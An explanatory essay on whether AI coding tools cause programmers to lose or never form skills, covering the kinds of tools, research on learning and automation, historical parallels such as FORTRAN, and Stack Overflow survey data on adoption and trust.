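# AI Coding Tools and Programmers' Skills: Adoption, Resistance and the Evidence on Deskilling

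## What AI coding tools do and what deskilling means

AI coding tools are programs that write, explain or change computer code on request. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Since 2021 they have gone from completing a line of code to carrying out whole assignments, and most professional programmers now use them. Programmers and researchers disagree about how this affects programmers' skills. Much of the disagreement is about "deskilling", a word people use to mean several different things.

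Suppose three programmers use AI coding tools. A recent graduate has never learned to debug, or find and fix the cause of a program's misbehavior, because a tool has fixed every fault she has met since her first course. A veteran debugged for fifteen years, then handed the work to a tool and can no longer do it unaided. A bank employee debugs as well as she ever did, but her employer has reorganized her work so that she only passes instructions to a tool, and a newcomer could learn the job in a week.

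The graduate is an example of unformed skill, because she never acquired an ability that she would have learned by doing the work a tool did for her. The veteran is an example of skill loss, the decline of an ability he once had, usually through lack of practice. The bank employee has kept her ability, but her job has changed. This is job deskilling, a change in the organisation of work that leaves a job needing less skill, whoever holds it.

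Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, retells the story of a junior engineer in San Francisco who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code", Anthropic's coding tool, because he relayed his manager's instructions to it. He grieved that a skill he had spent years building was now available to anyone. His position is close to the bank employee's, since he still had the skill. Srinivasa Desikan also cites the developer Namanyay Goel, who noticed during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation and had been pasting error messages into a chatbot instead of working out what they meant. Goel described a habit, though readers tend to take it as skill loss. He may still have been able to read the messages well once he had to.

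A fourth possibility is skill shift, a change in which abilities a job requires without a fall in the total. If the bank employee must now also write exact specifications and catch the tool's mistakes, her job might demand as much skill as before, but of a different kind. Research reviewed in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) suggests such a shift, with employers now valuing creative problem-solving, ability with AI and knowledge of the business above the technical coding skills they used to put first. However, the same paper uses "deskilling" to mean the erosion of individual expertise and cites Harry Braverman, whose theory was about how managers organise work, so a claim about deskilling can use the word differently from the source it cites.

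Each sense of deskilling needs its own measurement. To detect unformed skill, a researcher has to compare learners who had the tool with similar learners who did not, and test both groups without it. Testing the graduate before and after her course would show little, because she started with almost no skill and probably improved somewhat, and the results would not show how much more she would have learned without the tool.

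The right way to test for skill loss is to compare a person's unaided performance before and after they start using AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats skill loss as the most visible harm because performance drops on assessments that the person used to pass. The test also needs a comparison group, as a colonoscopy study shows. After clinics introduced routine AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, and that only nineteen doctors took part. Related measures, such as the number of adenomas per procedure, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile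 with a real loss of skill. For software engineering, the same review cites only self-reports and telemetry (automatic records of activity). Self-reports are especially unreliable here because people may not notice their own skills decaying, according to earlier work cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).

To study job deskilling, researchers need to measure the job's tasks, the training it takes, what employers ask for when they hire, and perhaps what they pay. Testing the workers would miss the change, since the bank employee would still pass. Skill shift is the hardest to establish. Researchers would have to measure every ability the job requires, including those that are growing, and add them up, but there is no agreed unit for the total. A study that measures only coding ability can detect a decline in it but not growth in other abilities.

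### Completion tools, chat assistants and coding agents

How much practice a programmer misses depends on what the tool does, and the tools fall into three kinds, which arrived in sequence.

A completion tool suggests the next lines of code while the programmer types. Small models did this before 2021, but GitHub Copilot brought it to a wide audience. According to *Programming by Chat* (2026), the first release in 2021 offered short completions at the cursor and could not run code or coordinate changes across files. The programmer remained responsible for everything else, but the work had started to change. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22% of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14% writing new code.

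A chat assistant answers questions and writes code in a conversation. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, made this common during 2023 and 2024. It was a general-purpose product, and many programmers copied code from it in the browser. Editors such as Cursor and Windsurf then put the conversation next to the code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) notes that people now ask for full functions, which is more code at a time than with completion. Programmers still chose which fragments to adopt and ran the result, but they could debug at least partly by relaying error messages to the chat.

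A coding agent carries out a whole task itself by reading files, editing them and running tests. Robbes and colleagues describe this as a loop. The surrounding software sends the task description to the model, which may reply with a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the request, with or without the user's approval, adds the result to the record of the exchange, and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as complete. An agent told to add a feature and make the tests pass can search the code, edit it until the program compiles, and keep editing until the tests succeed. Agents came into practical use in the first half of 2025 and spread quickly from March of that year. By mid-2026, nine in ten developers in a JetBrains survey were using them weekly.

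| Tool | Common from | Writing | Reading | Running and debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion tool | 2021 | The person, with short suggestions | The person reads each suggestion in place | The person |
| Chat assistant | 2023 | The model writes pieces; the person assembles them | The person reads, or skims, what they copy | The person runs the code and relays errors |
| Coding agent | 2025 | The agent | Anything from every change to none | Mostly the agent |

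The lower right corner matters most for skill. In April and May 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (*Code with Me or for Me?*, 2025) had 20 students, all regular Copilot users who were new to agents, spend 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with an agent called OpenHands. With the agent, their task correctness was 35% higher on average, and they spent about half as much of their own time. Much of the saving came from the agent debugging and setting up the software environment, which is the work the graduate in the opening example never did. Participants also found the agent's output hard to understand. The sample was small and the models were those of early 2025, but debugging has not moved back to the programmer since.

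The table gives a range for reading under agents because how much code a developer reads depends on more than the tool. With the same agent, a developer can delegate, accepting the code it produces without working through it, or supervise, directing, checking and correcting what it writes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes levels of autonomy in which a developer may approve individual commands and risky steps during a session, or may look only at the finished result. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for extreme delegation, in which a person accepts changes without reading them and pastes in errors without diagnosing them. People now use the term loosely, and one analysis of livestreams found practices under that label ranging from near-total delegation to fairly careful inspection.

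Product names are an equally poor guide to what a tool does. According to *Agentic Education* (2026), Copilot has gained an agent mode that edits many files and uses the terminal, and Cursor has changed in a similar way. A 2022 experiment on "Copilot" tested a very different tool from the one programmers use under that name today, so the date of a study matters as much as its title for understanding what it tested.

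Current agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The common measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, the nonprofit evaluator METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because agents were becoming too capable for the task set. METR added longer tasks, and its November 2026 update put the time horizon of recent models at about a human work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The research group Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of some 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, without access to the original code or the internet. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer working without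 AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

These are mostly tasks whose success a computer can check. The models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. When METR had them design evaluations for its research, its staff judged none of the results good enough to use.

### The skills at stake

Programmers need at least five abilities, and the tools bear on them unequally.

Writing code means turning what you want a program to do into working instructions. This requires a good command of a programming language and its libraries, the ready-made code that other people publish. Every kind of AI coding tool does some of this writing. Reading code means working out what existing code does and why. Programmers who delegate work to a tool don't need to read the code, but those who supervise the tool may have to read a lot of it.

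Programmers have learned from debugging, even when it was a chore. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, describe how programmers handled a fault before AI coding tools existed. They searched for answers, read explanations, weighed alternative fixes, and wrote one they could justify. Along the way they learned about unfamiliar libraries and the reasons behind design choices. Mehra and colleagues call this incidental learning because the programmers hadn't set out to learn. A programmer who pastes the error into an agent gets a working fix in seconds and skips this process. The proposed mechanism applies to both new graduates and veterans, but it predicts that graduates will not develop these skills and that veterans' skills will decline.

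Design is deciding how to divide a system into parts and what each part should do. Srinivasa Desikan quotes the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who taught a student team that, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes to its product without breaking something. None of the students could explain the design decisions. Storey calls the gap between a system and its team's understanding of it "cognitive debt". A team can build up cognitive debt without any member becoming a worse programmer, so it is evidence of lost skill only if the same people also do worse on a new problem.

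The fifth ability is judging whether code that someone else wrote is correct, safe and suited to its place in the program. Programmers have always reviewed colleagues' work, but reviewing becomes a large part of the day for those who use agents. Judging code depends on the other four abilities, so those still matter to a person who no longer types much code.

### How to read the numbers

Four statistical ideas come up again and again in the research.

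In a randomised trial, researchers assign tools at random, so on average the groups differ only in the tool they use. If programmers chose for themselves, the keen ones might pick the tool and do better because they are keen. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small example. Participants assigned the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach a result that took those with Opus 4.6 eight hours.

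A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually set it at 95%, which means that over many repeated studies the method would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a very wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In studies of skill, an interval that includes zero means the tool may have made no difference. This would be the case if test scores fell by 5 points and the interval ran from a 12-point fall to a 2-point rise.

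An effect size puts a difference on a common scale. The usual one, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If programmers without a tool average 70 on a test, those with it average 62, and the standard deviation is 16, then d is 8/16, or 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without the tool outscores about 69% of those with it. The same 8 points would be a huge effect if scores within each group varied by only a point or two.

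In a self-selected survey, people decide whether to answer, and those with strong feelings are more likely to do so. Suppose 10,000 programmers see a questionnaire, 500 reply, and 300 of those fear for their skills. The reported share is 60%. The usual 95% interval, about 56% to 64%, is narrow, but it accounts only for random sampling error. Depending on what the 9,500 who didn't reply think, the share among all 10,000 could be anything from 3% to 98%.

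## The arguments about lost skill and early use

The case that AI coding tools will cost programmers their skills usually has four premises, though people who make it seldom state all of them:

1. Programmers build skill, and keep it, through practice, including the time they spend stuck.
2. AI coding tools take over that practice.
3. Nothing equivalent replaces it.
4. Programmers will still need the skill.

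If the claims about practice are right, programmers will lose skill. That matters only if they still need the skill. Engineers lost their skill with the slide rule in the 1970s, and hardly any wanted it back. The claims about practice also apply differently to graduates who never learned to debug than to veterans who forgot how.

### Practice and getting stuck

Research on learning supports the claim about practice fairly well. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* draws on two bodies of it. The learning scientist Manu Kapur found that students who tried an unfamiliar problem before anyone explained it, and mostly failed, later understood and applied the ideas better than students who got the explanation first. He calls this productive failure. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice go worse but make the learning last, such as spreading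 sessions over weeks or mixing different kinds of problem. Both concluded that smooth performance early on is a poor sign of learning, which would include the smooth performance of a student who does every assignment with an AI tool.

Programmers often learn nothing useful from being stuck, though. Someone who loses an afternoon to two incompatible versions of a library learns only that those versions are incompatible. From the 1980s on, the psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues found that beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems unaided, because hunting for a solution uses up the attention they need to see how it works. AI tools can produce worked solutions to almost anything, and Sweller's evidence suggests beginners could learn more from these than from an afternoon of frustration.

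Students learn from a worked solution only if they study it, not if they paste it into an assignment and move on. Later work in Sweller's tradition found that worked solutions lose their advantage as learners improve, and that more advanced learners do better solving problems themselves. Kapur and Sweller are closer than they look, since Kapur's students also got an explanation after they had tried the problems. The claim about practice therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that people learn when they do the thinking. Hours spent stuck are a rough measure of that thinking, and some of them are wasted. A tool could in principle remove the wasted hours and leave the thinking, and much of the dispute is about whether people will use it that way.

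The evidence on keeping a skill is more indirect. Mehra and colleagues point to research linking reliance on GPS to worse spatial memory, and spell checkers to worse spelling, and they expect programmers' unused abilities to deteriorate in the same way. They may be right, but people relearn things faster than they learned them the first time, as Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s with lists of syllables he had memorized and forgotten. A veteran who has stopped debugging can probably recover much of the skill with some weeks of unaided work, while a graduate who never learned to debug has nothing to recover. For the individual programmer, never forming a skill therefore looks like a worse problem than losing one. Losing a skill does harm when there is no time to relearn it, such as when a payment system fails at night and the agent keeps proposing the wrong fix.

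### Who decides how the work gets done

How much practice a tool takes over depends on how the programmer uses it. *Echoes of AI* cites a study by Barke and colleagues, who found that people used completion tools in two modes. In acceleration mode, programmers knew what to write and used the tool to write it faster, while in exploration mode they were unsure and used it to look through the options. A veteran in acceleration mode gives up mostly typing, but a beginner in exploration mode gives up some of the searching and comparing that used to teach programmers things they hadn't set out to learn. Agents do both kinds of work, as well as debugging.

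Programmers can use AI tools without giving up practice. They can write a first attempt themselves and ask for criticism of it, refuse to accept a fix until they can explain it, or spend the saved hours on a harder problem. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (Kam, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 61% of professional developers named faster learning as a benefit of AI tools. The survey predates the spread of agents, and the respondents were judging their own learning, but at least some of them were probably right.

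The best reply comes from sociologists of work, who ask who gets to choose. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, wrote *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) about what happened to trades like his. Skilled workers used to plan their own work as they did it. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", advised managers to collect what the workers knew, do the planning in an office, and send written instructions to the shop floor. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It gives employers control and saves on wages, because once a job is divided they can pay skilled rates for the one part that takes skill and much less for the rest. Braverman thought this had already happened in computing, where the first data-processing staff did a bit of everything until employers sorted them into analysts, programmers, machine operators and keypunch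 clerks, each at a different rate of pay.

In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the sociologist Philip Kraft argued that managers were turning programming into routine work. They bought ready-made programs, set up teams in which a chief programmer did the design and the others filled in the parts, and adopted structured programming, which limits programmers to a few standard patterns for controlling the order in which instructions run. Computer scientists had promoted structured programming because it made programs easier to understand and to prove correct. Kraft thought it also made programmers easier to replace, and he compared it with the assembly line.

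With AI tools, individual good intentions may make little difference. A programmer whose manager counts finished tasks can't easily work more slowly in order to learn. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* describes a similar pressure in South Korean universities, where AI use has become so normal in class that students who would rather not use it hardly have a choice.

Junior programmers can also lose practice without using AI tools themselves. The same paper calls this absorption. Senior engineers give agents the small bug fixes and routine features that they used to give to new colleagues. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, who studied apprenticeship, described how newcomers learn a trade by starting with minor jobs and gradually taking on more central ones, and absorption removes the minor jobs. Matt Beane found something similar in operating rooms, where surgeons working through a robot no longer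 needed a trainee's hands, so the trainees mostly watched. The evidence for absorption in software is thinner, since it comes from 14 interviews with people in the researchers' own networks, and the eight juniors among them had not yet started work. Employment conditions in entry-level jobs exposed to AI had also begun to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so a fall in the number of junior jobs is not by itself a measure of absorption.

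Braverman's thesis has had critics from the start. Paul Attewell, in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), questioned both the theory and the evidence. Employers want profit, and deskilling is only one way to get it; a firm may do better with fewer, more capable workers. Much of the evidence came from case studies of particular trades, but the decline of some trades doesn't show what is happening to work as a whole, because skilled jobs may be growing elsewhere. Programming, Kraft's subject, is a decent example for Attewell's side. Packaged software and structured programming both became common, but programming remained well paid and employers struggled to fill jobs.

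Attewell's critique is about jobs, however, and doesn't address what happens to individual workers. An economy can gain as many skilled jobs as it loses while the workers who lost theirs never get one of the new ones. If the remaining software jobs require more judgment than before, that helps programmers who already have it but not juniors who have lost the usual way of acquiring it.

Braverman's scheme also fits coding agents awkwardly. His deskilled worker lost the planning and kept the execution, whereas a programmer who directs agents hands over the execution. This amounts to a promotion if she still does the planning, but the San Francisco engineer who called himself a proxy to Claude Code had lost the planning too.

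### Whether supervision counts as practice

A programmer who works with agents can end up reading a great deal of code. She may see more languages, libraries and designs in a month than she used to in a year, and she has to decide whether each change is right. So perhaps supervising agents already gives her the practice she used to get from writing code.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of automated industrial plants, gave the classic reasons for doubting this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted some 1,800 citations of the paper by late 2016. Her starting point is that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

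Taking over from an automated system requires a feel for the controls and a working knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. An operator who was an expert when the automation arrived may be closer to a beginner by the time he has to take over. He also has to do it when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Watching the system doesn't keep these skills up, partly because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

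Two of Bainbridge's remarks seem to apply to software in 2026. She observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors won't have. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A developer's blog essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her analysis to office work in which agents do the job and a person monitors them and steps in when something goes wrong.

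The comparison has limits, because a code reviewer rarely has only a few minutes to prevent an explosion, as a plant operator might. She can read slowly, run the program, and undo a bad change. Agents also make mistakes often enough to give a conscientious reviewer regular practice in finding them, which Bainbridge's operators did not get. But finding flaws in code is different practice from writing it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people remember material better when they generate it than when they read it, though most of those experiments used lists of words and show only that the difference exists. Supervision probably maintains reading and judgment, at least in people who already have those skills, and does much less for writing and debugging, but this is a guess, as the published evidence is thin.

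People can also deliberately restore the practice that automation removes. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. Airlines do something similar, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly manually more often, out of concern that autopilots were eroding their handling skills. Unlike airlines, most software companies have no regulator that can order them to spend expensive hours on practice.

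Mehra and colleagues argue that incidental learning "will not re-emerge on its own" and want to build it into the tools. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs alongside a coding agent and collects the agent's account of what it changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a running record of what the developer seems to know. When it finds a likely gap, it puts a question in a side panel for her to answer when she likes. If her answer confirms the gap, she gets a short lesson and, later, a check on whether she remembers it. In their worked example, an agent repairs a payment system that retries failed messages at fixed intervals, and the developer has to explain why growing, slightly random intervals are better.

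The design is sensible, but nobody has shown that it works. Mehra and colleagues, who work at Accenture, report encouraging reactions from coworkers who saw demonstrations, and plan user studies. The questions are optional, which protects the developer's concentration but makes them easy to ignore in a busy week. For now, the claim that nothing replaces the lost practice is better read as describing what happens by default.

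### FORTRAN, or why this may have happened before

Many programmers accept that the skill will be lost but don't think it matters, because their profession has lost skills before. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote machine instructions directly or in a slightly abbreviated form, and kept track of where each number was stored in memory. Compilers then made it possible to write in a more readable language by translating it into machine instructions. Few programmers today could write a page of machine code, and the profession doesn't regard this as a crisis.

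In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN language and its compiler, recalled programmers who saw themselves as a "priesthood" with skills too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed small aids that spared them clerical work but scorned more ambitious plans for "automatic programming", as people then called it, which would open the work to outsiders. Some complaints about AI tools sound similar.

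The skeptics also had good technical reasons. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978), Backus explained that earlier automatic systems made programs run five or ten times slower, when machine time was very expensive. His own team feared that customers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so it put enormous effort into making them efficient. IBM delivered the compiler in April 1957. By the fall of 1958, on Backus's account, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the IBM 704, the machine it was made for. Most of the skeptics changed their minds when they saw what it could do.

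The enthusiasts were wrong too. The team's 1954 proposal predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Nathan Ensmenger's history, *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010), describes how vendors sold automatic programming to managers as a way to depend less on programmers, who were scarce and hard to manage. As programming became cheaper, customers wanted more ambitious programs. Programmers remained scarce, and by the late 1960s people in the industry were talking about a "software crisis".

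The precedent of compilers is strong evidence against predictions that a tool that writes code will end the need for programmers. Its evidence on skill is more mixed than people who cite it tend to notice. Most programmers lost the ability to write machine code, or never gained it, because a tool took away the practice and nothing replaced it, just as the deskilling argument says. The loss did little harm because hardly anyone needed the skill anymore, and a few specialists, such as compiler writers, kept it.

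Programmers seldom have to read a compiler's output, because a programming language has exact rules that fix what each statement must do. If a FORTRAN program gives a wrong answer, the programmer looks for the mistake in her own FORTRAN and nearly always finds it there. No such rules connect a request in English with the code that a model returns. "Add a login page" leaves hundreds of decisions open, and the model may settle them differently each time. Getting identical code every time wouldn't help much, because the request would still leave those decisions open. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers, who use AI to write more than 80% of their code, must check it line by line because the model too often invents something that doesn't work.

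Another difference is that FORTRAN programmers kept the source code they wrote. To change a program, they edited the FORTRAN and compiled it again, so they could discard the old machine code. Programmers who use agents mostly keep the generated code but not the conversation that produced it, so whoever changes the system next has to work with that code or get another agent to. FORTRAN also relieved programmers of only part of the work. They still had to set out the calculation step by step, design the program, and find their own errors, whereas an agent can do a share of each of these tasks.

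The gap may narrow. Programmers once had to learn to trust compilers too, and the code from Backus's compiler sometimes startled even his own team. Better automatic tests, or software that proves a program meets an exact specification, would let people stop reading some generated code. But someone would still have to write the specification in a formal notation and check that it says what she meant. That work can fairly be described as programming in a higher-level language, as one would expect from the history of compilers.

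### How much skill the tools still call for

*Echoes of AI* assumes that human developers must remain able to change code by hand, whatever its origin. By late 2026 a reader could reasonably question this, since agents often finish programming tasks that would take a person about a week.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. Its engineers have some of the world's strongest models and strong reasons to use them, so if software development no longer needed people, one would expect to see it there.

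"Steer or contribute" could mean rewriting half of the change or telling the agent that it misread the request, and only some of that takes the skill a person gets from years of writing and debugging code. A count of changes also treats a one-line fix and a new subsystem alike. The share may also change. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports an interview from late November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains but insisted that humans would keep oversight.

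Most of the people steering agents at DeepMind learned to program before agents existed, so they resemble Bainbridge's first generation of operators. The 88% figure shows that they are using their skill, but not whether people trained entirely with agents could do the same job.

How long programmers will need the skill can only be forecast, and the answer matters much more to a nineteen-year-old student than to someone five years from retirement. If models soon become so reliable that nobody reads code, the student will have lost little by skipping the practice. If they continue to make rare mistakes that only an expert can catch, she could spend her career as the supervisor Bainbridge described, without the training to catch them. Learning to debug unnecessarily would waste some hundreds of hours, but failing to learn when she needed to would be slow and expensive to put right, especially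 if many of her contemporaries had made the same choice.

### Starting early in one's training

Advice to "start early" with AI conflates starting early in a person's training with starting early in the technology's life. A programmer with thirty years' experience who tried Copilot in 2021 was early to the technology, but tried it long after she had learned to program. A first-year student who starts using an agent in 2026 is closer to the reverse.

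Supporters of early use in training argue first that it motivates beginners. Beginners have traditionally spent their first weeks on error messages and exercises that print lists of numbers, and many give up. With an agent, a beginner can have a working game by the end of a weekend and a reason to find out how it works. Agents also widen access, since a learner with no teacher, no knowledgeable friend and weak English can get a patient explanation in her own language at any hour. She can also see far more code than a textbook holds, on problems she chose herself. Finally, employers increasingly expect new recruits to know the tools already, so a student who abstains on principle also takes a risk.

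The case against early use is that beginners can't yet tell good code from bad. Kam and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which developers with under a year's experience took 7–10% longer on some tasks with AI tools than without them. The study recommended extra coursework in basics such as data structures and debugging. Kam and colleagues also asked eight panelists from outside Google and thirteen advisers from inside it, all expert developers who use AI, what the work requires. Skill with the tools was one of four areas, along with core software engineering, neighboring engineering fields and non-technical abilities.

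That is good evidence that successful users draw on foundations, but it can't show that users need them to succeed. The researchers chose experienced developers who reported that AI had a major or transformative effect on their work, so someone who had learned to program entirely with AI could hardly have qualified. The McKinsey result also comes from an early generation of tools, and it contrasts with a trial at ANZ Bank, described in *Echoes of AI*, in which the developers least proficient in Python gained the most speed from Copilot. But as Bjork and Kapur would point out, a gain in speed doesn't show how much a developer has learned.

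Overconfidence is a more worrying problem for beginners. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites research by Prather and colleagues on novice programmers, in which the tools helped some students work faster, but those who struggled often overestimated how well they had done. Students who don't realize they are struggling may not ask for help. AI tools may also reduce motivation. In a diary study of young professionals by Kobiella and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT felt less challenged by their work and less ownership of it, and one questioned their own usefulness if the machine was as good.

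Schools faced a similar question with pocket calculators. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and often improved them. The exception was the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. This fits the advice to learn the foundations first, and suggests that beginners need not wait long before using the tools. But coding agents, unlike calculators, can make mistakes and do the whole problem, so the risk is presumably larger.

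These positions differ more on when students should use the tools than on whether they should. Hardly anyone wants to ban them from a whole education, and most teachers who like them want students to think first. A rule such as "try it yourself, then ask" would keep much of the motivation and access the tools provide, and Kapur's students worked in that order. The rule would be hard to enforce because it relies on tired students with deadlines to follow it.

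### Starting early in the life of the technology

For experienced programmers, the usual argument for early use is that practice with the tools compounds. Someone who has worked with agents for two years has learned how much to ask for at once, what to spell out, and which mistakes to expect. *Echoes of AI* found some support for this in an experiment from late 2024. Participants who used an AI assistant had a median completion time about 31% shorter than the others, and the estimated speedup for habitual users was about 56%. But people who benefit more from a tool are more likely to use it habitually, so the larger speedup may be a cause of habitual use rather than a result.

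But methods for using the tools go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the company's move from hand-written code to chatbots to 2023, and its move to agents to 2025. A programmer who became very good at copying snippets from a chatbot had about two years to benefit from that skill. Knowledge of the tools' weaknesses goes stale too, and can do harm. Anyone who learned in 2023 that models can't be trusted with changes across many files, and never checked again, was badly misinformed by 2026. Later tools also tend to need less careful prompting, so latecomers can catch up with little effort.

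Both outcomes occurred in the 1950s. Before FORTRAN, Backus had built a system called Speedcoding for the IBM 701. It simulated features that the machine lacked, which made programming easier but programs much slower. The IBM 704 had those features built in, and within a few years Speedcoding was no longer needed. People who learned FORTRAN in 1957 could still earn a living from it decades later. Nobody could have been sure at the time which skill would last.

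A sensible approach is to learn the tools by using them on real work and to be slow to spend time on tricks. The skills that last are probably those least specific to AI, such as saying exactly what you want and checking that you got it, which are also part of ordinary software engineering. An experienced programmer therefore risks little by waiting a year, or by starting now if she keeps doing some of the work herself. A beginner risks more, because she needs the same hours to learn the fundamentals.

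### Which claims an experiment can test

Comparing learners who had an AI tool with learners who didn't can show whether a skill failed to form, and it also directly tests whether practice builds skill. Several teams have run this comparison with programmers. A lower score in the AI group supports the claims that the learners needed the practice, that the tool replaced it, and that nothing made up for the loss, for that task and period. The same design can test whether programmers keep a skill, but it takes longer and costs more because it requires veterans who go months without practice before the test.

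Researchers need observation more than experiments to find out how much practice the tools take over. Screen recordings and activity logs can show how long programmers spend reading, writing and debugging with and without the tools. Laboratory experiments that tell participants how to use the tools can't show whether employers leave room for practice, so researchers need to study that in workplaces.

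Experiments can test possible replacements for the lost practice one at a time, but they cannot prove that nothing replaces it, since someone may always think of a new candidate. A trial could give half of a group of agent users a tool like SHIELD, or a weekly session without AI, and compare the two halves on unaided work some months later.

The claim that programmers will still need the skill is mostly a forecast about models and employers, which a skills test can't settle. But researchers could test one part of it now. They could give the same flawed, AI-written code to people who can program well unaided and to people who can only program with an agent, let both groups use their agents, and count the flaws each group catches. If the unaided skill made no difference, the main reason for preserving it would be gone, at least for that generation of models. If it made a large difference, the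 DeepMind engineers who steer those changes would be hard to replace.

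## What surveys and code records show about use and trust

How much practice programmers lose to AI tools depends partly on how many of them use the tools, for how many hours, and how closely they check the output. Most of the evidence on this comes from surveys, especially the one that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has run among its users every year since 2011. It began asking about AI in 2023.

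| Year | Responses | Use AI tools | Favorable view | Trust the tools' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 90,000 | 44% | 77% | 42% |
| 2024 | about 65,000 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | about 49,000 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | 30,903 | 83% (new question) | 62% | no comparable figure |

Programmers' use of AI coding tools has risen. The apparent fall in their trust is much harder to establish, because Stack Overflow changed its survey questions over the same period and probably also changed who got to answer them.

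### From trying the tools to using them all day

The use figures up to 2025 come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) reported that a further 26% of respondents in 2023 planned to start using AI tools soon, so the jump in 2024 was not very surprising.

The 83% for 2026 comes from a different question. Until 2025 Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their development process. In 2026, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, it asked about tools and agents "in your role at work" and gave respondents a list of kinds of tool to tick. The list pushes the figure up by reminding people of tools they would otherwise forget to count, such as a chatbot they ask about error messages. The words "at work" push it down by excluding people who use the tools only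 for hobby projects. Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. The four-point rise could therefore reflect growth in use or the changes to the survey.

Frequency of use has probably changed more. In 2025, 47% of respondents used some AI tool daily. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of the people who used coding assistants or agents used them every day. Agents seem to account for much of the change. In a smaller "pulse" survey from April 2026, described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents used agents at work daily, up from 14% in the 2025 survey.

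Of the 10,926 people who used AI every day, about 31% spent at least four hours of the working day with the tools and another 24% spent between two and four, according to *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the 2026 results. Among these daily users, 80% used AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow's (2026) overview of the results applies that figure to all respondents, but only daily users answered the question about hours. Those who reported at least an hour number roughly 8,900, or 29% of everyone who took the survey. Many respondents skipped the AI questions, so the right figure for all respondents lies somewhere between 29% and 80%.

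Four hours with an agent could mean four hours of careful supervision or four hours of delegation, and the time figures don't show which. The tasks people use AI for give a rough idea. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) lists generating code in familiar areas as the most common use (69%), followed by debugging, troubleshooting or refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), at 64%. People who generate code in areas they know can at least judge it. Using AI for debugging is more worrying, because programmers used to learn incidentally by doing it themselves.

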